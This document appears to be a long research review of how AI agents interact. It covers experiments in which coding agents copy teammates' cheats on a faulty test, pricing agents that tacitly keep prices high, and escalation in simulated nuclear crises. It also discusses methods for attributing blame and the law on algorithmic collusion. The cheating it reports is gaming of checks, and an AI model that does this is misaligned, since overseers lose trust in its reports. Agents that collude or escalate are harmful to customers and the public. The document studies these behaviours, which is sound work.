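| The acceptance sentence, working alone | 44% |
| A teammate's cheat, with no label and no acceptance sentence | 64% |
| A teammate's cheat, after an AI reviewer had judged it | 34% |
| A teammate's cheat, accepted and then reversed by an audit | 68% |
| A teammate's cheat, accepted, with the acceptance sentence | 96% |

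Starting from 6%, the sentence alone adds 38 percentage points and the cheat alone adds 58. Adding both effects would give 102%, and the actual figure was 96%. The two effects seem to be separate, although the ceiling of 100% could hide an extra effect of combining them. The comparison is approximate because these rows come from several experiments.

Vaid offers two explanations for the copying, and the table supports both. The first is that an accepted cheat suggests to other agents that cheating is allowed. The acceptance sentence does the same, and it led to cheating even when there was nothing to copy. The second is that a cheat shows other agents a method. The AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the agents that then saw one went on to cheat. The copied method does pass the test, whereas an agent that conforms in a debate may have no reason to think the others are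 right.

All 84 agents copied an accepted cheat when the record attributed it to a teammate, and 72 of 84 did so when the record presented it as their own earlier attempt. An agent that had cheated once and passed the check could therefore be almost as likely to cheat again as one that had seen a teammate's cheat pass.

The effect depended heavily on the model. With one accepted cheat in the record, GPT-4.1's cheating rate rose from 9% to 86%, and GPT-5.6 Terra's rose from 17% to 58%. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where the record included an accepted cheat. This result may not hold for other Claude models or other settings. Vaid cites an experiment by Hu and colleagues in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5.

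### Does the habit last and spread?

Agents that had seen an accepted cheat were also more likely to cheat on a new problem with an empty record. When the new problem came in the same conversation, 70% cheated, compared with 32% of agents whose first record had been empty. Most of the first group had probably cheated on the first problem themselves, so they may have been continuing their own behaviour. The difference mostly disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, with 39% cheating if the first agent had seen an accepted cheat and 32% if its record had been empty.

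Vaid tested how far cheating could spread from one agent in 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the unlabelled code of six neighbours. Each network had one planted cheater and 64 planted honest agents, and the other 191 were free to choose whether to cheat. On one problem, the share that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

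Most of the first 11% to cheat can't have copied the planted cheater, because only six of the 191 agents in each network (about 3%) could see its code. Another experiment suggests that they cheated because they saw teammates fail the faulty test. When agents saw six honest teammates fail it, 14% cheated. The choice of problem mattered even more. On a second problem, none of the networks' 3,055 submissions broke the rule.

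Warnings reduced cheating if they came early. After an honest teammate warned them in the team chat, 20% of agents used a cheat that had no label, while 82% used an accepted one. In another experiment, where the work of six teammates included one unlabelled cheat, the number of agents who cheated fell from 61 of 80 to 12 after one warning and 2 after two. A warning placed in the record itself made almost no difference.

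### Partners that never develop a shorthand

People who work together usually get more efficient at communicating with each other. In a reference game, one player describes an odd shape and the other has to pick it out from a board. A pair might begin with "the one that looks like an amber-orange colored dinosaur" and soon say only "the dinosaur". Linguists call this agreement on how to describe something a conceptual pact. It is specific to the pair, so a stranger might not understand the shorter description.

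Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific*, looked for such pacts in 45 pairs of GPT-5 agents and compared the agents with recordings of 42 human pairs. The boards held 20 shapes made from tangram pieces. The agents kept a full record of what they had said and seen.

| | GPT-5 pairs | Human pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds with a correct guess | 95.0% | 99.8% |
| Messages per correct guess, first 20 rounds | 2.03 | 3.93 |
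| Messages per correct guess, all rounds | 2.03 | 2.56 |
| Length of descriptions late in the game, compared with the start | About 90% | About 30% |

The agents could hardly have used fewer messages, since a round needs at least a description and a reply. But their messages averaged 59 tokens, compared with about 7 for people, and they barely shortened them. Their success also declined in later rounds, when a shared history should have helped most.

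The agents in each pair used the same words because they were the same model looking at the same shapes, not because they had formed a pact. Wang and colleagues tested this by making artificial pairs from rounds of two different games, matching speakers who described the same target at a similar stage but had not played together. Among people, the overlap in wording largely disappeared in the artificial pairs. Among agents, it was 98.2%, compared with 97.9% in real pairs.

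Messages that long will almost certainly overlap somewhat, so this measure could miss a small effect of shared history. The lack of shortening is better evidence, though still limited. The rules didn't reward agents for brevity, but they didn't reward the human players for it either. A game also ended as soon as an agent revealed the target's label, so agents referred to each shape only 1.7 times on average, compared with 3.9 for people. However, people already shortened their descriptions the second time they referred to a shape, while the agents barely did.

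### Pairs that keep talking

Agents may still form something like a relationship when they can choose their partners. Alisch, Murthy and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents*, put 50 agents with different personas on three simulated social platforms. The agents ran on Qwen3.5, had no goals and could write their own memories. The researchers ran the simulation ten times from the same starting point to distinguish recurring patterns from chance results of a single run.

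In every world, the agents first contacted many others and then focused on a few. Most pairs stopped talking and rarely resumed. Pairs that stayed in contact for seven hours in a row had about a 90% chance of continuing into the next hour. Some pairs formed in several worlds, more often than chance or the individual agents' sociability could explain.

The emotions and traits that two agents expressed in their first two hours of contact helped predict whether they would become a lasting pair. Alisch and colleagues estimated these from the model's internal activity as it wrote each message. Agents that expressed similar traits unusually strongly became lasting pairs at 1.30 times the overall rate of 4.2%, or about 5.5%. For emotions, the rate was 1.24 times the overall rate. For pairs with mismatched traits, it was as low as 0.59 times. Having similar personalities, as measured by questionnaires,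 made no clear difference.

These effects are modest, and information about the first contact didn't improve predictions that already accounted for how much the two agents talked afterward. The recurrence of particular pairs may also be specific to this setup, since with other models or other sets of personas, the same pairs didn't re-form more often than expected from the agents' sociability.

### Which results differ from a solo baseline?

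Vaid's copying result passes the test when the baseline is an agent with no partner. With no acceptance sentence in either case, showing agents a teammate's cheat raised cheating from 6% to 64%. Live teams added little compared with a scripted teammate. Agents cheated 96% of the time after reading a cheat that Vaid had planted in the record, and 94% of the time in the headline result with live teams. The live teams did, however, produce the first cheat without anyone planting it.

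In the reference game, agents that had never met matched each other's wording as well as real partners did, so the game fails the test. A single agent can't form a lasting pair, so the comparison for lasting pairs is instead with what chance and the agents' sociability would produce. By that comparison, lasting pairs pass in one configuration.

Ko and Geiping's debates show that changing the partner changes where a conversation ends, but their baseline is self-play, which is itself an interaction. The evidence on spiritual drift also lacks a solo baseline. The closest is an informal test in which Opus 4 was sent "hi" repeatedly and replied with fun facts about numbers, which is weak evidence that the second copy matters. A better test would give Opus 4 thirty turns with a partner that sends friendly, neutral messages written in advance. If Opus 4 still ended in blank space and Sanskrit, that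 would show that the drift doesn't require a second copy.

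## How can a joint outcome be traced to one agent or the other?

People usually test whether an action caused an outcome by asking whether the outcome would have happened without it. If a driver hadn't run a red light, there would have been no crash, so running the light caused it. This but-for test works well when a single action decides the outcome, but when two agents interact, often both pass the test or neither does. Passing the test also doesn't establish blame, because an agent can cause an outcome by accident.

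### When both agents pass, or neither does

In the ten-round tit-for-tat feud, A's accidental defection started the retaliation, and forgiveness in any later round would have stopped it. All eight defections, the accident and the seven that followed, therefore pass the but-for test, and each agent is responsible for four of them.

Chupilkin's war game has the opposite problem. When both agents attacked in the same round, either attack alone would have started the war. So neither attack passes the test, although something must have caused the war.

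Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, solve this by letting other circumstances change first. Roughly, an action is a cause if the outcome would depend on it after some set of other changes. Its degree of responsibility is

1/(k + 1)

where k is the smallest number of changes that makes the outcome depend on the action. If a candidate wins an election 6–5, each supporter has a degree of 1, because one switched vote would reverse the result. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other supporters would have to switch before one more vote could matter, so each has a degree of 1/6.

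Both agents in the feud have a degree of 1. When both agents attack in the war game, removing one attack makes the war depend on the other, so each agent has a degree of 1/2. In a war with a single attacker, the attacker has a degree of 1 and its partner has a degree of 0. The degrees in the feud add up to 2, so degrees aren't shares of a total.

Chance can also be a cause. The strategic nuclear war between GPT-5.2 and Gemini would not have happened without both GPT-5.2's decision to launch several tactical strikes and the accident that escalated them to all-out war.

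The degree of responsibility is harder to determine when one agent acts just before another. Suppose Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock breaks it a moment before Billy's would have. Chockler and Halpern count Suzy's throw as the only cause, but its degree of responsibility is 1 or 1/2, depending on whether we may imagine Billy's accurate throw missing. The same difficulty would arise if one agent launched a first strike moments before its enemy would have launched its own.

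Chockler and Halpern's measure of responsibility matches people's judgements fairly well. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) describes an experiment in which groups of people counted triangles. The measure predicted how participants divided responsibility among group members better than a simple but-for model did.

### Dividing an amount between two agents

Some outcomes, such as prices, are matters of degree. The Shapley value, a method from game theory, divides such an outcome by averaging what each agent adds over every order in which the agents could join. Two agents can join in only two orders. In the notation used earlier for the interaction effect, where 1 stands for the agent itself and 0 for a baseline agent in its place, the first agent's share is

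½[Y(1,0) − Y(0,0)] + ½[Y(1,1) − Y(0,1)]

For example, Keppo and colleagues reported prices about 0% above the Nash price for two short-sighted agents, 10% for a mixed pair and 22% for two patient agents. A patient agent adds 10 percentage points when its partner is short-sighted and 12 when its partner is patient. Its share is the average, 11 points, and the two patient agents' shares add up to 22. The interaction effect is only 22 − 10 − 10 + 0 = 2 points.

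An outcome can require both agents even when their effects are nearly additive. Replacing either patient agent would cut the price increase by more than half, so both pass the but-for test for a price 22% above the Nash price. But each raises the price almost as much with a short-sighted partner as with a patient one. Judging by the spread of the results, the true interaction effect could be anywhere from about 0 to 5 points.

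In the tit-for-tat feud, the agents' effects are far from additive, since the interaction effect accounts for 6 of the 7 defections that followed A's slip. The Shapley value assigns 3 of the 7 defections to A and 4 to B.

With two agents, the Shapley value always splits the interaction effect equally. Two identical agents in identical positions therefore each get half of the total, regardless of how a mixed pair behaves. The 11-point shares follow from this symmetry alone, so the interaction effect is more informative. It can also differ between cases with the same Shapley values, as the table shows for an outcome scored 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't.

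| Case | But-for test | Degrees of responsibility | Shapley shares | Interaction effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The outcome requires both agents' actions | Both pass | 1 and 1 | ½ and ½ | 1 |
| Either action is enough, and both agents act | Neither passes | ½ and ½ | ½ and ½ | −1 |
| Only A's action matters | Only A passes | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 | 0 |

All these calculations depend on what replaces the agent. When Keppo and colleagues paired a patient agent with a Q-learning program that had stopped learning, the price was only 2% above the Nash price. With two such programs as the baseline, the interaction effect would be at least 22 − 2 − 2 = 18 points, assuming the programs charged each other at least the Nash price. This comparison is rough, because the games with Q-learning programs never settled and the 2% figure uses the lower of the two final prices. Still, the two patient agents'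 effects look nearly additive against the short-sighted baseline and strongly interactive against the Q-learning baseline. The first baseline isolates the effect of patience, while the second isolates the effect of using a patient language model instead of a simpler program.

Removing a seller doesn't provide a neutral baseline either. The remaining seller would have a monopoly, and its best price would be about 1.80. The two patient agents also charged that price, so by this comparison neither agent affected it.

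### Replaying a run

Averages over many games don't explain what happened in a particular one. For that, an experimenter can use replay:

1. Restore the run to a point just before a chosen turn, including both agents' prompts and notes.
2. Change one thing, such as a message, a move or the model behind one agent.
3. Let both agents continue from there, many times.
4. Do the same without the change and compare the results.

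*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) describes five kinds of change an experimenter can make: asking the same model to decide again, forcing a particular action, replacing a tool's result, editing the agent's history, and switching to another model from a chosen turn on.

Asking a model to decide again can hide the effect of its habits. Suppose agent A defects by accident and agent B, which always retaliates, starts a feud. If B decides again, it will retaliate again, but if A decides again, it will probably cooperate and there will be no feud. A's accident therefore looks like the only cause. Replacing B with a more forgiving agent would also prevent the feud, showing that B contributed to it.

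Each version needs many runs because the agents behave partly at random. Shah notes that hosted models can vary even at a temperature of 0. If an outcome happens about half the time, the measured difference between two versions has a margin of error of about 60 percentage points with five runs of each, and about 14 points with 100 runs of each.

The unchanged runs in step 4 matter because an agent may do better on a second attempt anyway. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) tested this with 62 failed runs of single agents that handled refunds, recalls and damage reports for a simulated online shop. When Canale and Soulis restarted the agents at a random step and repeated the original action, the agents succeeded 27.7% of the time. Canale and Soulis then asked 13 models to replace one action in each run. The best model, Grok 4.7, raised the success rate by 51.3 percentage points compared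 with repeating the original action at the same step.

In one of these runs, the agent had failed to send a customer a complete email. Most models replaced the email, and the agent then succeeded in nearly every rerun, compared with one in five when it sent the original. Gemini 3.8 Flash changed a refund one step earlier, and the agent failed all five reruns, compared with two of five with the original refund. Gemini's correction therefore seems to have made the agent less likely to succeed.

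Restored copies of a run can agree with each other yet differ from the original, so checking a restoration requires comparing it with the original run. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, saved 24 states of a simulated environment in which tools sometimes failed at random. Five restored copies of each state always agreed with each other, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved states had left out the current position in the sequence of random numbers, and saving it as well removed the differences.

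Editing an agent's history changes what the agent reads but not what has already happened. If an experimenter deleted a nuclear strike from an agent's record, the agent would still have lost territory to the strike, so it would face a situation that could never have arisen in an unedited run. To measure the strike's full effect, the experimenter has to start the replay before it.

Even so, editing the record can help explain a model's behavior. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite an experiment by Liu and colleagues on repeated social dilemmas, games similar to the prisoner's dilemma. Replacing 78 of the 80 rounds in the record with invented cooperation raised one model's cooperation rate from 6.9% to 97.4%, so its earlier defection was evidently not a fixed disposition. To trace the defection to the partner, an experimenter would have to rewrite only the partner's moves.

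### Choosing the turn

Restarting from an early turn gives every later decision another chance to go differently. Suppose a war depends entirely on a decision in turn 7 that is equally likely to go either way. Restarting from turn 3 would avoid the war half the time, even if nothing important happened in turn 3. Shah addresses this by looking for the latest turn at which deciding again still changes the outcome.

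This rule picks out one turn, so it can't describe an outcome that required two. For such outcomes, Shah calculates Shapley values for the turns. In a simulated example where a failure required two bad steps, the method assigned them values of 0.44 and 0.45, and assigned almost nothing to an irrelevant third step. The sum was close to the correct total of 0.91.

Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, took 47 failed runs of a single coding agent and restarted each from many different steps, about 331 times per run, to estimate the agent's chance of success at each point. In some runs most of the drop came at a single step, while in others the chance fell gradually. The drops add up to the agent's chance of success at the start, so each step's drop can serve as its share of the failure.

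The same method could divide an outcome between two agents that take turns. If a simulated crisis starts with an 80% chance of peace and ends in war, and the chance falls by 50 points over A's turns and 30 over B's, A's share is 5/8. But the method compares each decision with what the same agent usually does. If an agent always attacks when threatened, its attack would not lower the chance of peace, and the drop would be attributed to the agent that made the threat. When agents move at the same time, as in the pricing markets, the experimenter would also have to redraw each agent's move separately.

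### What the agents say about their reasons

Reading an agent's reasoning takes much less work than running hundreds of replays, but it is less reliable. Keppo and colleagues report that one agent explained a price of 1.79 as "avoiding a potential price war", but they caution that such statements don't explain how the model reached its decision. An agent's account of its partner can also be plainly wrong, as when agents in the simulated nuclear crisis attributed their opponents' accidents to character.

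Replay can test a stated reason by changing only that reason, as Fish and colleagues did with worries about price wars. But even if a written reason influences later decisions, it may not be why the agent chose the price it was explaining.

### Finding the responsible agent automatically

Developers would like a model to read the record of a failed run and name the agent and step that caused the failure. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the first benchmark for this, Who&When. Three experts labelled the decisive error in each of its 184 records of failed runs by teams of agents. An error is decisive if correcting it would have turned failure into success, which is a but-for test. If several errors qualify, the earliest counts. Under this rule, A's accident would be the decisive error in the tit-for-tat feud and the seven retaliations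 would not count, although forgiving any one of them would have ended the feud.

The experts were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels. GPT-4o named the right agent 53.5% of the time when it read the whole record at once. It found the right step more often when it read the record one step at a time, but still only 14.2% of the time.

Results have improved a lot since then. Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, had GPT-4o trace how errors spread from step to step before choosing a step. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, asked newer models directly and got similar or better results. The short records in the table average about nine steps, while the long ones can exceed 100.

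| Method | Short records: right agent, right step | Long records: right agent, right step |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 29.1%, 19.1% | 12.0%, 4.2% |
| GPT-4o with error tracing (Liao and colleagues) | 66.7%, 50.0% | 74.1%, 32.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra (Zheng and colleagues) | 65.1%, 52.4% | 67.9%, 35.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Zheng and colleagues) | 66.7%, 50.8% | 82.1%, 35.7% |

The percentages Zheng and colleagues report imply that they tested only about half of the benchmark, including 28 long records, so small differences between the rows mean little.

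More complete records also help. Who&When leaves out what each agent read before it acted. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, collected 220 failures with this information. Their best method for reading records found the right step 17% of the time without the agents' inputs and the description of the system, and 30% of the time with the full record. When the method could also rerun parts of the failed task, it found the right step 33% of the time and the right agent 67% of the time.

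Chen and colleagues also use a different rule for responsibility. If one agent makes a mistake and another has the job of catching it but doesn't, they attribute the failure to the second agent. The earliest-error rule would usually attribute it to the first. Both agents pass the but-for test, so the choice between them is a convention, and a method can lose points for following a different convention from the one used to score it.

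Much higher scores are possible when the cause is known in advance. In *RecordRoute* (2026), Duan, Li and colleagues trained a simple text classifier that found the exact step in 90.9% of the failures in a benchmark called Who&When Pro. According to *ReCast* (2026), the benchmark's makers inserted one error into a successful run and kept the run only if it then failed. The same method found the right step in only 27.1% of Chen and colleagues' natural failures. It had far fewer natural failures to learn from, which may explain part of the gap, but natural failures also needn't have a single cause.

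The labels may be a poor guide to causes. Shen and colleagues asked four OpenAI models to mark the first mistake in each failed coding run, then measured the agent's chance of success just before and after the marked steps. The chance didn't fall at 64 of the 95 steps they checked. Restarting the agent where its chance of success had fallen sharply raised the expected success rate from 44% to 57%, while restarting at a step the models had marked lowered it slightly. But if an agent makes the same mistake in most of its runs, its chance of success wouldn't drop when it repeats the mistake, so some of the 64 steps could still be real mistakes.

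These benchmarks contain only failed tasks, in which agents were supposed to work towards the same goal and at least one made a mistake. Two sellers that keep prices high may never make a mistake by their own standards, and changing one price might not bring the others down. Replacing one seller with a different one and rerunning the market would reveal more about such a pair than searching for the decisive step.

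## Who is answerable when no one agreed to the outcome?

Replaying a market might show that two pricing agents raised prices together, but a court would still have to decide whether anyone did something wrong. Legal responsibility usually depends on what people agreed, what they knew and what care they owed to others. Courts have the most experience with this problem in antitrust (competition) law, because sellers kept prices high without speaking to each other long before they used software.

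### Why an agreement matters

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade. In *Bell Atlantic Corporation v. Twombly* (2007), customers sued large telephone companies that had behaved in similar ways. The Supreme Court held that such a lawsuit can't proceed on parallel conduct alone and must include facts that suggest an agreement. According to Faegre Drinker's *If It Takes Two to Tango, Do They Conspire?* (2007), the Court had already decided in *Theatre Enterprises* that firms may act in parallel even if each knows how the others are likely to respond.

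Donald Turner, a law professor who later ran the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, gave the classic defence of this rule in 1962. He argued that a seller with few rivals can't sensibly ignore them when it sets a price, so a judge who banned parallel high prices would have to order sellers to behave irrationally or set prices for them. Richard Posner, later a federal judge, replied that sellers who tacitly keep prices high are choosing to do so, and that penalties could deter them as they deter other cartels. US courts have mostly sided with Turner.

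EU law prohibits both agreements and "concerted practices". The European Court of Justice explained in 1972 that firms engage in a concerted practice when they knowingly replace the risks of competition with practical cooperation, even if they never reach an agreement. A firm may adapt to what its rivals do or to what it expects them to do, but it may not make direct or indirect contact that influences a rival's conduct or reveals the firm's own plans. The Court has also held that parallel prices prove a concerted practice only if nothing else can plausibly explain them.

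### Two shops that never make contact

Suppose two shops each tell a language model agent to maximise long-run profit, and their prices settle near the joint-monopoly level. Each agent has access only to public prices and its own shop's sales, and the shops' managers have never spoken to each other.

The shops have probably not broken US law, and buying the same software wouldn't by itself change that. In *Gibson v. Cendyn Group, LLC* (2025), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected a claim that competing hotels broke Section 1 of the Sherman Act by independently licensing the same pricing software. Baker McKenzie's *United States Ninth Circuit on algorithmic pricing* (2025) notes that the Justice Department takes a tougher view and that other appeals courts may disagree. The shops would probably still be acting legally if their managers discovered what the agents were doing and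 left them running, because the law lets firms act in parallel even when they know how their rivals will respond.

EU law would probably give the same answer, because there was no contact. Messages between the agents would change that. A harder case is an agent that raises its price for a few seconds at night, when nobody is buying, so that only the rival's agent notices.

The legal test for collusion differs from the one economists use. Two agents that punish each other's price cuts are colluding in the economists' strict sense, but their owners may have done nothing illegal. An agreement between two managers to fix a price is illegal even if their software isn't good enough to maintain that price.

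Software weakens Turner's argument somewhat, because a court can order a firm to change an agent's instructions even though it can't reset a manager's expectations. In 2018 the economist Joseph Harrington proposed a legal ban on pricing algorithms with properties that support collusion, whether or not anyone agreed to collude. Such a ban would need a reliable test for those properties, and researchers still dispute which tests show that an algorithm punishes rivals' price cuts.

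### What British and American officials have said

British law, like EU law, prohibits agreements and concerted practices. In *AI and collusion* (March 2026), the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) accepts that agents told to maximise profit might learn to coordinate without anyone intending it, but it doesn't say that this alone would break the law. The CMA notes that it can open a market investigation, which may let it fix a problem without proving that the firms reached any understanding.

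The CMA also advises firms to test how an agent responds to different prompts and to consider explicitly instructing it not to collude. Such instructions are unreliable on their own, since their effect varied widely across the experiments described earlier.

Daniel Glad, then in charge of criminal antitrust enforcement at the US Justice Department, warned companies in a 14 May 2026 speech, *Old Crime, New Code*, that "The model did it" is not compliance. In Glad's view, intent "travels with the human decision" to contribute to a system and rely on it, so a manager who knowingly uses an agent to coordinate with a rival can't blame the agent.

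That warning is narrow. Glad's main example is two competitors that feed confidential data into the same model and follow its recommendations, each understanding that its data will shape the other's prices. The two shops share no data and have no such understanding. Glad also said Section 1 requires a "meeting of the minds" and that the speech previewed no theory for bringing charges. Glad expects software to leave more evidence than a traditional cartel, because every query to a pricing model is logged. But a log in which one agent plans to avoid a price war shows only that agent's plan. A&O Shearman's *US DOJ signals criminal risk for AI powered pricing tools* adds that no court has yet tested how criminal law applies to pricing algorithms; a 2015 case ended in a plea deal.

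### RealPage and the flow of data

RealPage sells software that recommends rents to landlords. The Justice Department sued it in August 2024 and added six landlords to the case in January 2025. Its *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) describes two alleged agreements by landlords, one to share confidential data through RealPage and one to use its software in a way that aligned their prices.

Under the settlement proposed on 24 November 2025, the software generally can't use competing landlords' confidential data when it recommends a rent. RealPage can train its models on such data only if the data are at least 12 months old and don't come from active leases. It can't stop landlords from rejecting a recommendation, and any limits on price changes must treat increases and decreases alike. A monitor will check compliance for three years.

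The litigation has several branches:

- A federal judge approved the Justice Department's settlement with RealPage, which, as WSOC-TV reported, requires no admission of wrongdoing. MLex's *RealPage settlement with US DOJ, states gets final approval* (2026) dates the approval to about 18 May, although its summary calls the approval preliminary.
- On 4 September 2026, the Justice Department proposed a settlement with Pinnacle, one of the landlords.
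- Nine states settled with another landlord, LivCor, for $7 million. The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's *AG Campbell Secures $7 Million Multistate Settlement With Property Management Company LivCor* said that their case against RealPage and three other landlords was continuing.
- A federal court in Tennessee approved settlements worth nearly $360 million in a class action by renters, according to Strupp (2026), in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*.

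The RealPage terms wouldn't do much about the two shops, because they allow software to use a landlord's own data and public information, and each shop's agent sees only that shop's own data and public information.

The Pinnacle terms come closer to regulating how a pricing program behaves. According to the Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2026), Pinnacle couldn't use outside software that uses competitors' rents to limit the rent cuts it recommends. A vendor can check its code for a rule like that. But a language model agent can tend to avoid price cuts without one, so the vendor would have to test what the agent does.

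### California's law on shared algorithms

The California Legislature's *AB 325* (2025), which took effect on 1 January 2026, defines a common pricing algorithm as any method that two or more parties use and that relies on competitor data to influence a price or other commercial term. The law firm Alston & Bird (2025) points out that this includes public data, so the law covers more than the RealPage settlement does.

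The law makes it illegal to use or distribute such an algorithm as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade. It also prohibits anyone who uses or distributes one from coercing others to adopt its recommendations, even if there is no conspiracy. Paul, Weiss' *California Restricts Use of Common Pricing Algorithms* adds that the law doesn't affect a pricing tool that only one firm uses.

The definition is unclear about whether the two shops share an algorithm if they run their agents on the same model. Both agents use competitor data, but each shop wrote its own prompt. Even if a shared model is enough, customers would still have to prove a conspiracy or coercion.

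AB 325 does make it easier to start such a case. A complaint only has to make a conspiracy plausible and needn't include facts that tend to rule out independent action. Adams James, Ohana and Ziser Smith summarise the change in *AB 325 and SB 763* as "same prohibited conduct, new lower pleading standard". Customers of the two shops might therefore get far enough to demand the agents' logs but still lose the case.

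### Four candidates for responsibility

The firm that deploys an agent is the obvious candidate for responsibility, because it chooses the goal, earns the profit and can turn the agent off. The Pinnacle case shows that the authorities will pursue the users of pricing software as well as its maker. The best argument against holding the firm responsible is that it controls only half of the interaction. Its agent might price competitively against most rivals, and the firm can't compare its prices with the Nash price, which can't be observed in a real market. To find out how its agent behaves with a rival's, the firm would need to know how the rival's agent works, and asking the rival could itself be illegal contact.

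The developer of the model can change the behaviour of every agent that runs on it. This matters most if many competitors use the same model, since correlated advice can then raise prices even if no seller reacts to another. Glad also warned that most AI providers train on what users type by default, so a model could absorb confidential data from competing firms and its later advice could reflect that data. But a developer usually doesn't know the market or set the agent's goal. GPT-4's prices depended heavily on which of two lawful prompts it received, so it's hard to describe high prices as a defect in the model.

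Unlike either seller, an online marketplace can see both sellers' prices and sales. EU law already gives platforms a role in some cases. In *Eturas* (2016), a travel booking system had messaged travel agencies to announce a cap on discounts. The European Court of Justice held that a court could presume that agencies had taken part in a concerted practice if they knew of the message and didn't object. However, a platform that polices high prices gains power over every seller's prices and may have its own reasons to prefer high ones.

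That conflict of interest may be weaker than it looks. In the standard two-seller market, moving from the Nash price to the joint-monopoly price raises total revenue by only about 1%, because fewer customers buy. So a marketplace that takes a percentage of revenue would gain almost nothing from the higher price, and one that charges a fixed fee per sale would lose about 23% of its income.

Whoever wrote the prompt may have had the most direct influence on the outcome. In *Is the Next Antitrust Problem the Prompt to an AI Agent?*, Jain and Kiran (2025) had two Gemini agents decide how much of two products to supply. With a neutral prompt about efficiency, the agents divided the products between them after two rounds. With a prompt about dominating the competition, they took five rounds to specialise partially. Jain and Kiran, both software engineers, propose that firms disclose their pricing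 prompts.

However, their result is a weak basis for blaming prompt writers. They describe only ten rounds with each prompt, and a writer who asks for "efficient production" has no obvious reason to expect the agents to divide the market. The writer is also often an employee, and the employer would usually be responsible anyway.

The firm that deploys the agent is the best default choice to hold answerable, because it can change the agent's goal, monitor the results and stop the agent. The case for holding the developer responsible is stronger when its model leads to high prices under many ordinary prompts and the developer knows it.

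### When the leader isn't the one that profits

A price leader can earn less than its follower, so it's unclear which of them should pay. The table compares the patient leader and short-sighted follower from the standard market with the Nash outcome. Each seller's overcharge is its price increase multiplied by the share of customers who buy from it.

| Seller | Price | Extra profit per round | Overcharge per round |
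|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | 1.64 | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| Follower | 1.55 | 0.07 | 0.04 |

If a court confiscates the extra profit, the follower pays about five times as much as the leader. If each seller compensates its own customers, the leader pays more than the follower, and far more than it gained. The leader also started the price increase, while the follower only did what was best for itself in each round.

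Under US law, each proven conspirator is liable for the whole harm, and victims can recover three times their damages. If a legislature also banned high prices that arise without a conspiracy, it would also have to decide how to assign blame, such as whether to penalise the seller that led the price rise or the one that profited from it.

### Human control with an AI adviser on each side

Governments often promise that a person will approve any use of force. If AI advisers on both sides react to each other, that person can approve every step and still fail to control the overall outcome. Suppose each adviser recommends a response 20% stronger than the other side's last move. Each response looks measured, but after ten of them the level of force is about six times what it was at the start (1.2^10 ≈ 6.2).

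The adviser may also shape what the person knows. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes a US military strategy with three parts called sense, make sense and act. AI is central to the second, where it organises and analyses incoming information for commanders. The strategy also includes plans to integrate nuclear command and control. A commander who receives both the description of a threat and the recommended response from the same system has little basis for rejecting either.

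Meaningful control would therefore have to include more than a final approval:

- People would set limits on the whole exchange in advance, such as a level of force that no series of responses may exceed without a new political decision.
- Commanders would have enough time to decide, and a source of information that doesn't pass through the adviser.
- Someone would have to consider whether the opponent's last move was an accident or a reaction to their own side's behaviour.
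- Leaders would be able to contact the other side directly, for example to admit an accident, which no agent in Payne's simulated crisis did.

These limits would also have to apply to the first move, since most of the wars in Chupilkin's game began there.

After Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (2026) reports that no written statement released after the talks contained that agreement. Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) that China said in its account that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without giving details. Two years earlier, the White House had affirmed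 human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons in its written account of a meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi.

Being "involved" could mean as little as pressing a button to accept a recommendation. Even a stricter promise would be hard to verify. Fujimoto and Benz point out that inspectors under a Cold War missile treaty could measure neutrons to tell a banned missile from a permitted one that looked identical. No comparable measurement shows how much a commander relied on an AI adviser.

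### Is there a gap in responsibility?

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that learning machines create a "responsibility gap". We normally blame people only for what they could foresee and control, but neither the maker nor the user of such a machine can fully predict what it will do. The gap seems to widen when two agents interact, because even a developer that understood its own agent perfectly might not foresee what it would do with another company's agent.

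The law rarely requires people to foresee exactly how harm will happen. Someone who owes a duty of care must take reasonable precautions against the kind of harm that a sensible person would expect. Experiments with escalating and colluding agents have been public since 2024, so a company can hardly claim that such interactions were unforeseeable. Victims also don't always have to prove which of two careless people hurt them. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters fired carelessly towards a third, and one shot hit him in the eye. California's Supreme Court held both responsible unless they could show whose shot it was.

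This reply works well for physical harm but less well for war. If two companies' delivery robots learn to race each other and hit a pedestrian, existing negligence law is mostly adequate. In war, a state is responsible for any strike its armed forces carry out, whatever advice its commanders received. But international criminal law generally requires intent and knowledge, so a commander who reasonably believed a mistaken warning may not be guilty of a crime.

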